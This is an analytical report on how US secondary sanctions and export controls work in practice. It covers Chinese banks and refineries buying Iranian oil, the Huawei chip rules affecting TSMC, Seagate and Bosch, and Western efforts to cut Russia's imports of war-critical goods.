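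A bank in this position can ask OFAC for a licence to pay or, if it is Chinese, ask the commerce ministry for permission to refuse payment. In a case that began in 2024, a Chinese company sued a European company that had suspended a payment because of American sanctions. The dispute ended when the European company obtained an OFAC licence and paid. This solution depends on the US government's willingness to allow the payment.

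Two American banks already face lawsuits of this kind over an earlier payment. In July 2023 Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled energy company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through the two banks, which never completed the transfers. In February 2024 OFAC sanctioned the trader as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the banks told Haiyue that the money was frozen or had gone to OFAC. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in February and March 2026 for the $40 million plus interest, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The courts agreed to hear both cases but had not ruled when the firm wrote. The cases are especially difficult for the banks because the payments went through the United States, where American law clearly applied.

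### What China's own banks did

Shortly before the 1 May holiday, and before China publicly ordered defiance of the sanctions, the country's bank regulator privately advised caution. The National Financial Regulatory Administration told the largest banks to review their business with the five refineries and temporarily stop making them new loans in yuan, but not to call in existing loans. Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* attributes this account to people familiar with the instructions, which officials gave orally.

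The advice shows how the regulator responded to the American warnings. The banks could keep their existing loans to Hengli while avoiding new ones that might lead the Treasury to punish them. Part of Hengli's planned credit was revolving, meaning it could borrow, repay and borrow again, so a long pause in lending could have caused it difficulty. The advice came a day or more before the blocking order, so it does not prove that the banks later disobeyed the order.

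The large state banks had previously complied with American sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and even on senior officials in Hong Kong, because they feared losing access to dollar clearing. Beijing had used Bank of Kunlun, which Washington had already cut off, for Iranian payments. Beijing has regularly denounced US sanctions as illegitimate, but it had quietly allowed its largest companies to comply, according to Bloomberg.

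A government that controls its banks can manage this contradiction better than the EU could. European officials had to threaten private companies with lawsuits and fines that national governments were reluctant to impose. Chinese officials can decide how much risk each bank should take and instruct it informally. For a Chinese state bank, *H* therefore depends more on what its regulator currently wants than on the text of the blocking order.

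President Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. He later said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, which gave banks another reason to wait before making any lasting change.

### The war and the blockade

The US Navy began blockading Iran's ports and shipping in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and on 21 June OFAC licensed sales of Iranian oil, including sales in dollars and sales to American buyers. Few companies could safely use the licence. Just Security's *Decoding the Treasury Department’s Actions on Iran* explains that the licence left in force the terrorism sanctions on the Revolutionary Guards, who are involved throughout Iran's oil industry. The State Department had also not announced waivers of the sanctions Congress had written into law. OFAC revoked the licence on 7 July, after Iran attacked ships in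 the Strait of Hormuz and the United States responded with air strikes.

The navy resumed the blockade on 13 July. *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reported that by late August traders were offering Chinese buyers fewer Iranian cargoes for autumn delivery, at higher prices. Figures for the year as a whole understate the decline. Kpler, which tracks ships, estimated that China had received about 1.2 million barrels a day from Iran in 2026 up to August, only slightly less than a year earlier. Some of that oil had left Iran before the blockade and waited in tankers or storage tanks near Malaysia and China. *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (Gnana, 2026) showed the more recent fall.

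In September Kpler recorded no exports of Iranian crude for the first time since it began counting in 2013, according to AiSeek's *Iranian crude shipments fall to zero under reinstated naval blockade* (2026). In late November Brooks dismissed rumours that Iran was getting round the blockade, arguing that China's total crude imports were still about 2 million barrels a day below their pre-war level, the amount Iran used to export. That fall exceeds the 1.2 million barrels that Kpler counted as coming from Iran, so part of it probably reflects other oil that the war has held up. The fall is still consistent with a blockade that was continuing to stop most Iranian cargoes.

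Export figures from after February 2026 cannot isolate the effect of the sanctions. The United States listed Hengli 11 days after the blockade began, so any cargo that failed to reach Hengli may have been unable to leave Iran.

### Operation Economic Outcast

The Treasury began its new campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, on 24 August, when the navy was already stopping Iran's ships. Besides listing nearly 60 targets, OFAC added digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping to the sectors of Iran's economy covered by a January 2020 executive order. OFAC can sanction any foreign person or company that operates in a covered sector, without having to show a link to a particular sanctioned party. It can also restrict the correspondent accounts of a foreign bank that knowingly handles significant business for the sector. A leasing company that rents an aircraft to an Iranian airline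 would risk sanctions even if the airline were not on the SDN list.

Orrick considers this mainly a signal of where OFAC intends to enforce, because earlier laws and orders already gave it most of these powers. OFAC also suspended five general licences that had allowed, among other things, academic exchanges and money transfers to relatives.

Four days later the Treasury proposed to bar American banks from keeping accounts for the five United Arab Emirates branches of the Egyptian bank Banque Misr. American banks would also have to take reasonable steps to stop payments that reach the branches through another foreign bank. Banque Misr's operations in other countries would keep their access to American banks. The Treasury said that between January 2024 and June 2026 the five branches had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies that might belong to Iran's shadow banking networks. These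 are chains of front companies and exchange houses that receive and spend money abroad for Iranian customers. The proposal relies on the same anti-money-laundering provision that the Treasury used against China's Bank of Dandong in 2017.

The proposal could do damage before it became final. Orrick notes that many banks and other institutions that the Treasury named under this provision closed before it issued a final rule. The public had until 1 October to comment.

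The August list included dozens of companies from mainland China and Hong Kong but no major Chinese bank. 信報財經新聞 attributed the omission to Washington's wish to protect a fragile trade truce with Beijing and to avoid a second economic conflict during the war. Orrick thought the campaign's success might depend on whether the Treasury acts against larger Chinese companies and banks.

Later rounds also focused on intermediaries. In October the Treasury sanctioned ten entities and 16 individuals, including banks and currency dealers linked to Iran, according to IranOilGas Network's *U.S. targets Iran-linked banks and oil networks*. On 23 November it sanctioned two dozen exchange houses and front companies, some in the UAE, Turkey and Hong Kong, according to Shalal (2026) in *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*. The same day, the Treasury's financial-crimes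 bureau, FinCEN, said it had identified nearly $15 billion of transactions since January 2025 that might belong to these networks.

### Whether the threat could stop the trade

One explanation is that secondary sanctions failed to stop Chinese purchases because they are weak against a great power. China has its own currency, a huge domestic fuel market, and banks that the state can protect. It can also retaliate. It controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, and in late April 2026 it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. Analysts at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, expected stronger countermeasures if Washington sanctioned the refineries' banks or a major state-owned company.

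The behaviour of the largest Chinese companies supports a different explanation, that Washington never used its strongest threat. The state oil companies avoided Iranian crude for years, although no Chinese law told them to. The bank regulator paused new loans after an American alert and two letters, before the Treasury had punished any large banks. Sanctions failed against companies that did little business in dollars, but the threat alone influenced those with a lot to lose. In Europe, Total also withdrew from Iran without Washington having to sanction it.

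Washington had good reasons not to go further. China's largest banks handle payments for companies worldwide, including American importers and the factories that supply them. Suddenly closing the banks' dollar accounts would leave many of those companies unpaid and could frighten lenders everywhere. The United States would bear part of the loss even if Beijing did not retaliate.

Bankers in Beijing know that the United States would be very reluctant to impose such a penalty, so they may think it very unlikely. They can still find it sensible to avoid Iran. If a large bank could earn $50 million a year from Iranian oil payments but would lose $100 billion if penalized, a one-in-2,000 chance of the penalty each year would cancel out the profit. The threat therefore keeps the largest banks out of the trade.

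The threat of losing access to dollars does much less to deter the small banks that remain. Payments in yuan between two Chinese banks settle through China's central bank, so no American bank has to take part. To stop them, Washington would probably have to threaten a large bank over what small ones were doing, or demand that Beijing end the trade. Beijing might agree, since a few billion dollars a year in cheap oil is worth much less than one large bank's access to dollars. It might also refuse, for fear that Washington would make the same demand over Russia or advanced chips. The United States would then have to choose between causing a financial crisis and backing down in public.

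The evidence supports the second explanation better than the first, at least for the large banks. But a future president would also face the damage that carrying out the threat would do to the United States. The Trump administration had accepted the consequences of a war with Iran and still did not sanction China's large banks. It used warships to stop the oil, which did not require Chinese banks to cooperate but did require the navy to stay. By late November, Brooks thought the blockade's effect had peaked, because Iran's leaders had seen the president's party lose the midterm elections and expected to have to hold out only until January.

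## Huawei and the foundries that made its chips, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Huawei was China's largest telecoms company and the world's second-largest phone maker. On 16 May that year BIS put it on the Entity List with 68 affiliates outside the United States, and added 46 more in August. US prosecutors had accused Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, among other offences. American suppliers needed a licence to sell the company almost anything, and BIS would refuse by default, according to *BIS's Expansion of Foreign Direct Product Rule Targeting Huawei* (Mark, 2020).

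The listing did not stop Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) from supplying Huawei, because TSMC's chips contained too little controlled American content to exceed the de minimis rule's 25% limit. TSMC is the world's largest foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other companies' designs. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed many of the chips in Huawei's phones and network equipment but had no factory, so it relied on TSMC to make them. According to the International Business Times, Huawei provided 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019 and was its second-largest customer, after Apple.

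An American chip designer such as Qualcomm therefore needed permission to sell Huawei a phone processor, while HiSilicon could have a competing processor made in Taiwan. American companies were losing sales, and Huawei was still getting chips. The Commerce Department accused Huawei of "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the listing, the law firm WilmerHale reported.

BIS had also issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running, partly because as many as a quarter of America's rural phone carriers used Huawei equipment. Congress authorised $1 billion to help them replace it. BIS let the licence lapse in August 2020 and kept only a provision for cybersecurity research.

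### A chip designed in Shenzhen and etched in Taiwan

On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. Suppose HiSilicon's engineers in Shenzhen design a phone processor, and TSMC etches the design into silicon on an American machine. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), TSMC needs a US licence to send Huawei the chip if three conditions hold:

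- The etching machine is essential to making the chip and is itself a product of specified US technology or software.
- Huawei or a listed affiliate produced the design.
- TSMC knows that the chip is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

The processor meets all three conditions. A separate provision covered the design file if HiSilicon's engineers had made it with the specified American software, which chip designers generally use.

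The design condition left Huawei another way to get chips. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, designs standard processors for many phone makers. TSMC could etch one of these on the same American machine, and MediaTek could sell it to Huawei without a licence, because Huawei had not designed it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in May 2020 that the rule did not affect off-the-shelf foreign goods, or goods of Huawei's own design going to unlisted companies. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, also said "standard products" could continue, according to Gizchina's *TSMC confirms that it has not received orders from Huawei* (2020).

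The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the condition three months later. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), effective 17 August, applied to a chip from a covered factory "no matter from whose design". A licence was now required if Huawei took any part in the transaction, or if the chip would go into a component or device that Huawei made, bought or ordered. The table shows how both rules apply to chips that TSMC etches on American machines.

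| Chip and buyer | May 2020 text | August 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei buys a processor that HiSilicon designed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Huawei buys a standard processor from MediaTek | No licence | Licence needed |
| A camera-module maker buys a standard chip to fill an order from Huawei | No licence | Licence needed |
| Huawei orders a chip of its own design for delivery to an unlisted television maker | No licence | Licence needed |

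Companies had complained to BIS that they could not trace who had contributed to a chip's design, since several firms often work on one. The August rule removed the need to do so by applying no matter who designed the chip, which also made it much broader. It also addressed a complaint that foreign firms could sell Huawei goods that their competitors under US rules could not. After August, a Taiwanese designer could no longer easily take over Qualcomm's lost sales, because it also depended on factories with American machines.

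An industry association asked BIS to exempt chips made with technology several generations old, but BIS refused. It agreed to consider licence applications case by case for goods that could support only 4G or older networks, and kept the presumption of denial for other goods.

### Why TSMC stopped

TSMC complied at once, taking no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and planning to stop shipments on 14 September, the last day BIS allowed delivery of chips already in production, according to Caixin Global (2020). AnandTech described widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders to stockpile chips before the deadline. In October TSMC said it had shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September, but its chief executive would not say whether it had applied for a licence, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post.

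TSMC lost little by giving up Huawei, its second-largest customer. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), managers told investors that they were filling the empty capacity with other customers' orders and still expected revenue to grow by more than 20% that year. It grew by about 31% in dollars. Demand for chips was strong during the pandemic, and many people bought another phone with a TSMC chip instead of a Huawei phone. *B*, the profit TSMC gave up by complying, was therefore much smaller than Huawei's share of its sales suggests.

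TSMC risked heavy losses if it broke the rules, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of its illegal sales and cut it off from American goods. When an analyst asked on the same call whether TSMC could build an advanced factory without American technology within five or ten years, management replied that advancing without the best available equipment would be "extremely difficult". No country could offer TSMC a complete set of advanced chipmaking tools free of American technology, whereas in 1982 one French company could make the turbine rotors that GE was forbidden to supply.

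TSMC risked little punishment at home for complying, since Taiwan depends on American weapons and did not want to force the company to supply Huawei. TSMC had obeyed American restrictions for five years before Taiwan adopted a comparable one, putting Huawei on its own export-control list in June 2025. A year later Taiwan still did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), and its leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry that had given the island the world's fifth-largest stock market.

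### Huawei's losses and its return to phones

Huawei's revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, according to its annual reports. Its phone shipments fell much further, from about 240 million in 2019 to, by analysts' estimates, about 35 million in 2021.

Part of that fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper brand, in November 2020 so that Honor could buy chips again. Honor had been shipping about 70 million phones a year. Without Honor's phones, the 2019 figure is about 170 million, and the remaining business still shrank by roughly four-fifths in two years. Huawei had also lost access to Google's apps under the 2019 listing, which hurt its sales in Europe. But its total phone shipments still rose in 2019, and the collapse came after its chip supply stopped.

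The United States still allowed some suppliers to sell to Huawei. Between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to figures released by a congressional committee. A licence's value is the most that a supplier may sell, and actual sales can be much lower. Licences allowed Qualcomm to sell Huawei 4G phone processors and Intel to sell it laptop chips. BIS revoked some of these licences in May 2024, including Qualcomm's and Intel's.

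The 4G licences brought American companies some revenue and kept Huawei in business, but they left its phones without the fast connections that rivals offered. They also gave Huawei's customers a reason to wait. If BIS had refused all supplies, Huawei would probably have lost more money in the short run and had a stronger reason to find Chinese suppliers quickly.

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G speeds and a processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. The Canadian research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that the chip was made with a 7-nanometre process. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024, about 3% below its 2020 peak before adjusting for inflation.

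American law may have covered the Mate's processor as well. SMIC's factories contained American machines, and under the August 2020 text their use could bring a chip for Huawei under US jurisdiction even if a Chinese company designed, made and sold it within China. The head of BIS told Congress in March 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken US law. But the threat that stopped TSMC was much weaker against SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since December 2020 and had already lost easy access to many American goods. Bank of Kunlun, similarly, could no longer be threatened with the loss of its dollar accounts after Washington had closed them. SMIC also had Beijing's support, and refusing Huawei would have meant turning away one of China's most important companies.

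### Seagate, Bosch and the suppliers' warnings

BIS's largest penalty over Huawei was for sales of ordinary hard disk drives. Seagate, an American-run company that makes drives in Asia, kept supplying Huawei after August 2020, while its two competitors stopped. Seagate had concluded that the FDPR did not cover its drives. BIS disagreed and in April 2023 fined it $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion of them, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*.

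BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of exactly twice the profit would deter a seller interested only in money if it thought the chance of punishment was above 50%. BIS also warned that Seagate could lose its export privileges if it broke the rules again within five years, which would be a much larger loss for a company that needs American technology to make any drives.

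The rule could also apply to a company without its managers realising. In June 2026 the German engineering group Bosch agreed to a $36 million settlement over $72 million of sales to Huawei (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). Two German subsidiaries had sold Huawei motion and pressure sensors, as well as security software for cars, between September 2020 and September 2024.

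The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) explains how German products came under American law. For nine of the eleven sensor models, Bosch deposited thin layers of silicon using machines that another non-American company had built with specified US technology, so those sensors met the manufacturing test. The car software came under the rule because Bosch tested each new version on foreign-made microcontrollers that were products of US technology. The sensors and software were in the lowest category of American control, so they would ordinarily need no licence for most destinations.

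A compliance employee in Germany confused the FDPR with the de minimis rule and told managers in an email of 25 August 2020 that sensors with less than 25% American content were unaffected. A week later, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch warned Bosch that anything processed on the company's equipment might be off limits to Huawei. In 2021 the supplier of the silicon machines asked Bosch to certify that it would not use them for Huawei, and Bosch staff signed, relying on the mistaken email. In 2023 a third company refused to let Bosch sell its chips to Huawei and mentioned Seagate's fine.

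These letters show how the rule made private companies enforce it on one another. A machine maker that wanted to keep its access to American technology had a reason to question its customers, and they had a reason to question theirs. Bosch had several chances to stop, but a large potential loss does not deter a firm whose managers think the law does not apply to them. Its American export-compliance team consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part of the time.

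Bosch called the violations "unintentional", according to Reuters reporter Freifeld. The company disclosed them itself and avoided prosecution. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported that Bosch had made more than $11.4 million on the sales, so it paid about three times its profit. Other companies could learn from the case that even an ordinary sensor needs a full review of the machines used to make it, and the cost of these reviews may encourage overcompliance.

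### Nearly three million dies for Sophgo

TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei directly, but Huawei still obtained TSMC chips through an intermediary. In autumn 2024 TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, a processor for training and running AI, and found a die made by TSMC. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a processor can contain several. TSMC traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and told American and Taiwanese officials, as its annual report confirmed, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Confirms It Notified US About Shipping Chip To Banned Company*.

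Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report to prove it, according to TechPowerUp. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design and that most had probably reached Huawei, the South China Morning Post reported. The later Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so 3 million would make at most 1.5 million processors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* gave a lower estimate of around a million.

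Under the August 2020 text, TSMC needed a licence if it knew the dies would go into Huawei's products. "Knowledge" in the export rules includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a foundry cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. TSMC argued that its place in the supply chain limited what it could know about the final user (Taipei Times, 2025). That explanation is reasonable for a simple component in a crowded market but less convincing for a large order of advanced AI dies from a small Chinese designer. Even then, a foundry would have to distinguish a disguised Huawei design from a legitimate one.

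In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a fine of $1 billion or more. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the sales, so this implied sales of at least $500 million. BIS had taken no official action at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In December John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but his letter's only evidence was the April report. A Democratic senator's letter in July 2026 still cited the same report, which suggests that the investigation had not led to a public penalty by then.

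In January 2025, BIS had already told foundries to presume that an advanced chip needed a licence unless they could show otherwise through specified checks. Under that presumption, a front company could no longer get an AI die made simply by describing it as something else. But the measure depended on a separate worldwide licence requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

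Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that this had unintentionally removed the foundry rule's force. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still break US law. Warren replied that he had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement against diversion through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to the Reuters reporter Alper, Moolenaar also asked BIS to enforce the rule and warned of another failure like the one involving Sophgo.

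An interim rule in November 2026 barred foundries from relying on their customers' stated specifications to judge how powerful a chip was. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they proved that their chips complied (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The pause threatened deliveries of phone, television and car chips made with 14- and 16-nanometre processes, which are about a decade old. The designers of those chips may have had nothing to do with AI or Huawei, but TSMC could lose far more from another case like Sophgo's than from a few weeks of delayed deliveries.

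### Using an Ascend chip anywhere

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would stop enforcing the diffusion rule, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips. It named the 910B, 910C and 910D and said their makers had probably violated US export controls. The warning relied on an older provision that bars anyone from buying, selling, using or servicing an item under US jurisdiction if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

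A data-centre company in Malaysia could break US law by switching on Ascend processors it bought from Huawei, even if it paid in yuan and employed no Americans. That risk arises if TSMC or SMIC supplied the dies without a licence that the FDPR required. The guidance exempted people who obtained the chips only to analyse them, so firms such as TechInsights could keep taking them apart.

The Commerce Department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, but soon replaced this with a warning about the risks of using them. The change mattered because the provision applies only to those who know of a violation, and the chips may not all have the same history. Still, a company that had read the guidance would find it hard to claim it didn't know. Banks would face the same difficulty a year later, after OFAC explained how traders disguised Iranian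 oil.

China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May that anyone who implemented or helped implement the American measure might break Chinese law. A few days after the guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Ascend processors, but withdrew the statement the next day. Fear of American penalties may explain the withdrawal, though the government said the project was private.

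The number of foreign sales the guidance prevented is hard to estimate because Huawei had few processors to export. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Those customers had less to fear from the guidance than foreign buyers did, because BIS would have trouble punishing a Chinese cloud company for using a Chinese chip at home without hurting American firms that sold to it. Beijing was also encouraging companies to buy Huawei's processors.

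### A weaker Huawei and richer Chinese suppliers

Supporters of the 2020 rule can point out that it moved Huawei from the most advanced chipmaking process available to one about five years old. Huawei's best phone in October 2020 had a 5-nanometre processor that TSMC had made before the deadline. The Mate 60, released nearly three years later, had a 7-nanometre processor. TSMC had been making 7-nanometre chips in large numbers since 2018, and by the time the Mate 60 appeared it was making 3-nanometre processors for Apple.

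Critics argue that the rule helped create a competitor to TSMC. Huawei accounted for 14 percent of TSMC's 2019 sales, or about $4.8 billion, which was more than the $3.1 billion SMIC earned from all its customers that year. Until 2020 Huawei had good reason to buy from TSMC, whose chips were better. Once TSMC refused its orders, Huawei had to spend on Chinese factories and have its engineers help solve their problems. SMIC's revenue reached $8 billion in 2024.

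Some of that growth would have come without the rule. China had set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, five years before the Huawei listing, and SMIC earned much of its money from ordinary chips for other customers. But the rule gave the programme a large customer that needed advanced chips and could no longer get them abroad, which subsidies alone could not have done. By the time BIS responded with a rule on Huawei's suppliers in December 2024, they had been learning for four years.

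The origin of the chips is better evidence than either company's revenue. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC-made dies in the Ascend 910C, along with memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei would have had much less reason to use a front company and risk its discovery if SMIC could already have made enough equivalent dies at a reasonable cost. Sales of Ascend processors are also a poor measure of Chinese manufacturing, because Huawei could keep assembling them from its stock of Taiwanese dies.

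Forecasts of Huawei's chip production in 2026 differed widely. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, but in December it reported that White House officials were working with an estimate of "a few million". Those officials had also concluded that CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system that links 384 Ascend chips, performed as well as an Nvidia system with 72 chips. They cited this comparison in favor of letting Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China.

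Moolenaar disputed both points in his December letter. He wrote that CloudMatrix won its comparison by using more than five times as many chips, and that a country's total computing power mattered more than the speed of one system. He cited a report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's advanced capacity to put Huawei's orders first. He also doubted that China could make the 910C in quantity without TSMC, and noted that Huawei's next design, the 910D, relied on a less advanced process. Moolenaar wanted to keep the controls, so he had a reason to stress Huawei's weakness. But the teardown and the reported rationing support him, and Huawei's own chief executive had said in June that the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements.

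The evidence up to the end of 2025 therefore favours the view that the rule held Huawei back, above all in AI processors, where it still relied on dies from Taiwan. It also supports part of the critics' case, because chips made by SMIC had returned Huawei to the 5G phone market within three years. Teardown evidence that SMIC had made the dies for millions of Ascend processors would support the critics much more strongly than another year of rising revenue. The White House had already eased its policy on Nvidia, partly because of a forecast that China could make Ascend processors on that scale.

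## Russia's trading partners, 2022 to 2026

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BIS extended the FDPR to all of Russia. Unlike the Huawei rule, which relied only on threats to foreign manufacturers, the Russian rule also included an incentive for their governments, since a country that adopted similar controls could keep its companies out of the American licensing system.

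The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) created two versions of the FDPR, one for Russia as a whole and a stricter one for listed military buyers. Foreign sellers of covered goods needed a US licence, which the bureau would generally refuse. In March the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) applied the same restrictions to Belarus, which had let Russian troops invade Ukraine from its territory.

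The exemption covered a list of countries that, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS had found to be committed to "substantially similar export controls" under their own law. Suppose a German company and a Turkish company make the same machine tool with controlled American technology. The Turkish company needs an American licence to sell the tool to Russia, while the German company needs only its own government's permission, which the government will refuse under EU rules. The tool stays out of Russia in both cases, but Germany avoids the kind of dispute over jurisdiction that Europe had with Reagan in 1982.

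### Who joined

The first list of exempt countries had 32 members: the 27 EU states, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. South Korea was left off because it had hesitated to adopt its own controls, and its phone and car makers feared they would need American licences. Seoul promised matching controls, and Washington agreed to exempt it about a week after the rule took effect. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined the list in April. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a Kyiv School of Economics study, also counts Taiwan and Singapore among the governments that restricted exports to Russia.

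Alarm at the invasion explains most of this speed. European governments had been planning sanctions with Washington before the war began, and they had much stronger reasons to keep weapons parts from Russia than avoiding American licensing requirements. South Korea is better evidence that the exemption mattered, because it was far from the fighting and agreed to restrict exports once its exporters faced those requirements. Even after promising controls, South Korea and Taiwan continued to report meaningful exports of war-critical goods to Russia until early 2023.

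### What Russia could still buy

Risinger and Hilgenstock tracked 50 types of goods that the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan consider most useful to Russian weapons makers, such as chips, navigation equipment and computer-controlled machine tools. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade figures, so they added up its trading partners' figures. The value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to its pre-war level, although the war had increased Russia's need for them. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. For two important kinds of chips, Hong Kong replaced the Western suppliers, which may mean that Western chips were still arriving by a new route.

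Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) used Russian customs records to compare trade that Western governments banned with trade they did not, before and after the invasion. Imports of a product from a country that had banned its sale to Russia fell by 55%. Other suppliers made up part of the loss, and Russia's total imports of the banned products fell by 27% through 2023. In a second paper, Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that trade often declined months before a ban took effect, and that some trade declined even though it was never banned. They estimated that Russia lost about a month and a half of imports over two years because of this anticipation.

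In *Decision to leave*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues used trademarks to identify who replaced Russia's lost Western trade. They found that industrial and dual-use goods under neutral countries' brands made up for 23–39% of it. Middlemen in neutral countries made up for another 20% by reselling Western-branded goods through routes they set up within months. Together, these goods replaced 43–59% of the lost trade.

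Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) give a less favourable account of the controls in *Working Around Sanctions*. They found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced a third of the sanctioned products and two-thirds of the strategic ones. They counted products, so a cheap component that Russia replaced easily has the same weight as an expensive one that it could not replace.

The FDPR caused only part of the fall. Most of the lost exports had come from countries exempt from the rule, where national law stopped the sales. The rule mattered more for sellers elsewhere, whose trade was hard to police. Hilgenstock (2025) reports in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* that Chinese-made substitutes accounted for 59.7% of Russia's war-critical imports in 2023. Another 24.9% were goods that coalition companies had made outside the coalition, and 14.2% were goods made inside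 the coalition and resold. The FDPR could cover a chip made in Malaysia by an American company, but BIS would have to trace the sale through a chain of resellers.

### The threat to foreign banks

The resellers still needed banks, which President Joe Biden targeted on 22 December 2023 with Executive Order 14114. The White House (2023) warned foreign banks that they risked losing access to the US financial system if they handled significant transactions for Russia's war industry. The order lets the Treasury act against a bank that serves anyone OFAC has listed for working in Russian sectors such as technology, defence, construction and manufacturing. The Treasury can also act against a bank that handles sales of specified goods to Russia, even if no listed person takes part. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the order applies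 whether or not the bank knew what it was handling. The Iranian bank rules applied only if the bank knew or should have known.

In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of Russia's war industry to include everyone it had sanctioned under its main Russia order, among them the large banks Sberbank and VTB. After that, a Turkish bank could put its dollar account at risk by handling a payment from Sberbank, even one for furniture.

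According to Tandon (2023), Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo had said that large banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates mostly avoided sanctions trouble already and that the order was aimed at smaller ones. But the large Chinese banks became much more cautious. A Russian lawyer working with companies in China told Newsweek that some banks still handled yuan payments but took longer to check them. Newsweek also reported that Chinese exports to Russia were 15.7% lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, and that machinery exports fell for the first time since the end of 2022. By April the larger banks had stopped accepting yuan from Russian companies, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. Those payments did not pass through New York, so the banks were responding to secondary sanctions.

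The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites reports of refusals and delays at banks in Turkey, the UAE and Central Asia as well. *A game of cat and mouse* (2025), a report from the Polish research institute OSW, argues that countries such as Turkey were responsive to pressure because they helped Russia for profit and earned more from the West.

Makarin and Nigmatulina's main results stop in 2023, so no study that separates listed from unlisted goods isolates the order's effect as well as theirs isolated the effect of the export bans. The evidence for 2024 rests mostly on timing, and EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) makes the best case. Russian imports surged at the end of 2023 and then fell, even though strong domestic demand and a stronger rouble should have increased them. EconPol blamed payment difficulties, which the American orders had made worse.

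A source close to the Russian government also complained that China sometimes "lets us down and stops payments" (The Moscow Times, 2025). A study from the Valdai Club, a Russian think tank, concluded that secondary sanctions had seriously damaged cooperation with China, according to Naked Capitalism's *US Secondary Sanctions "Have Seriously Damaged" Russia-China Bilateral Cooperation* (2025). Russian analysts had little reason to exaggerate the effect of US sanctions, but the article also promoted a rival payment system, and stressing the damage would strengthen the case for one.

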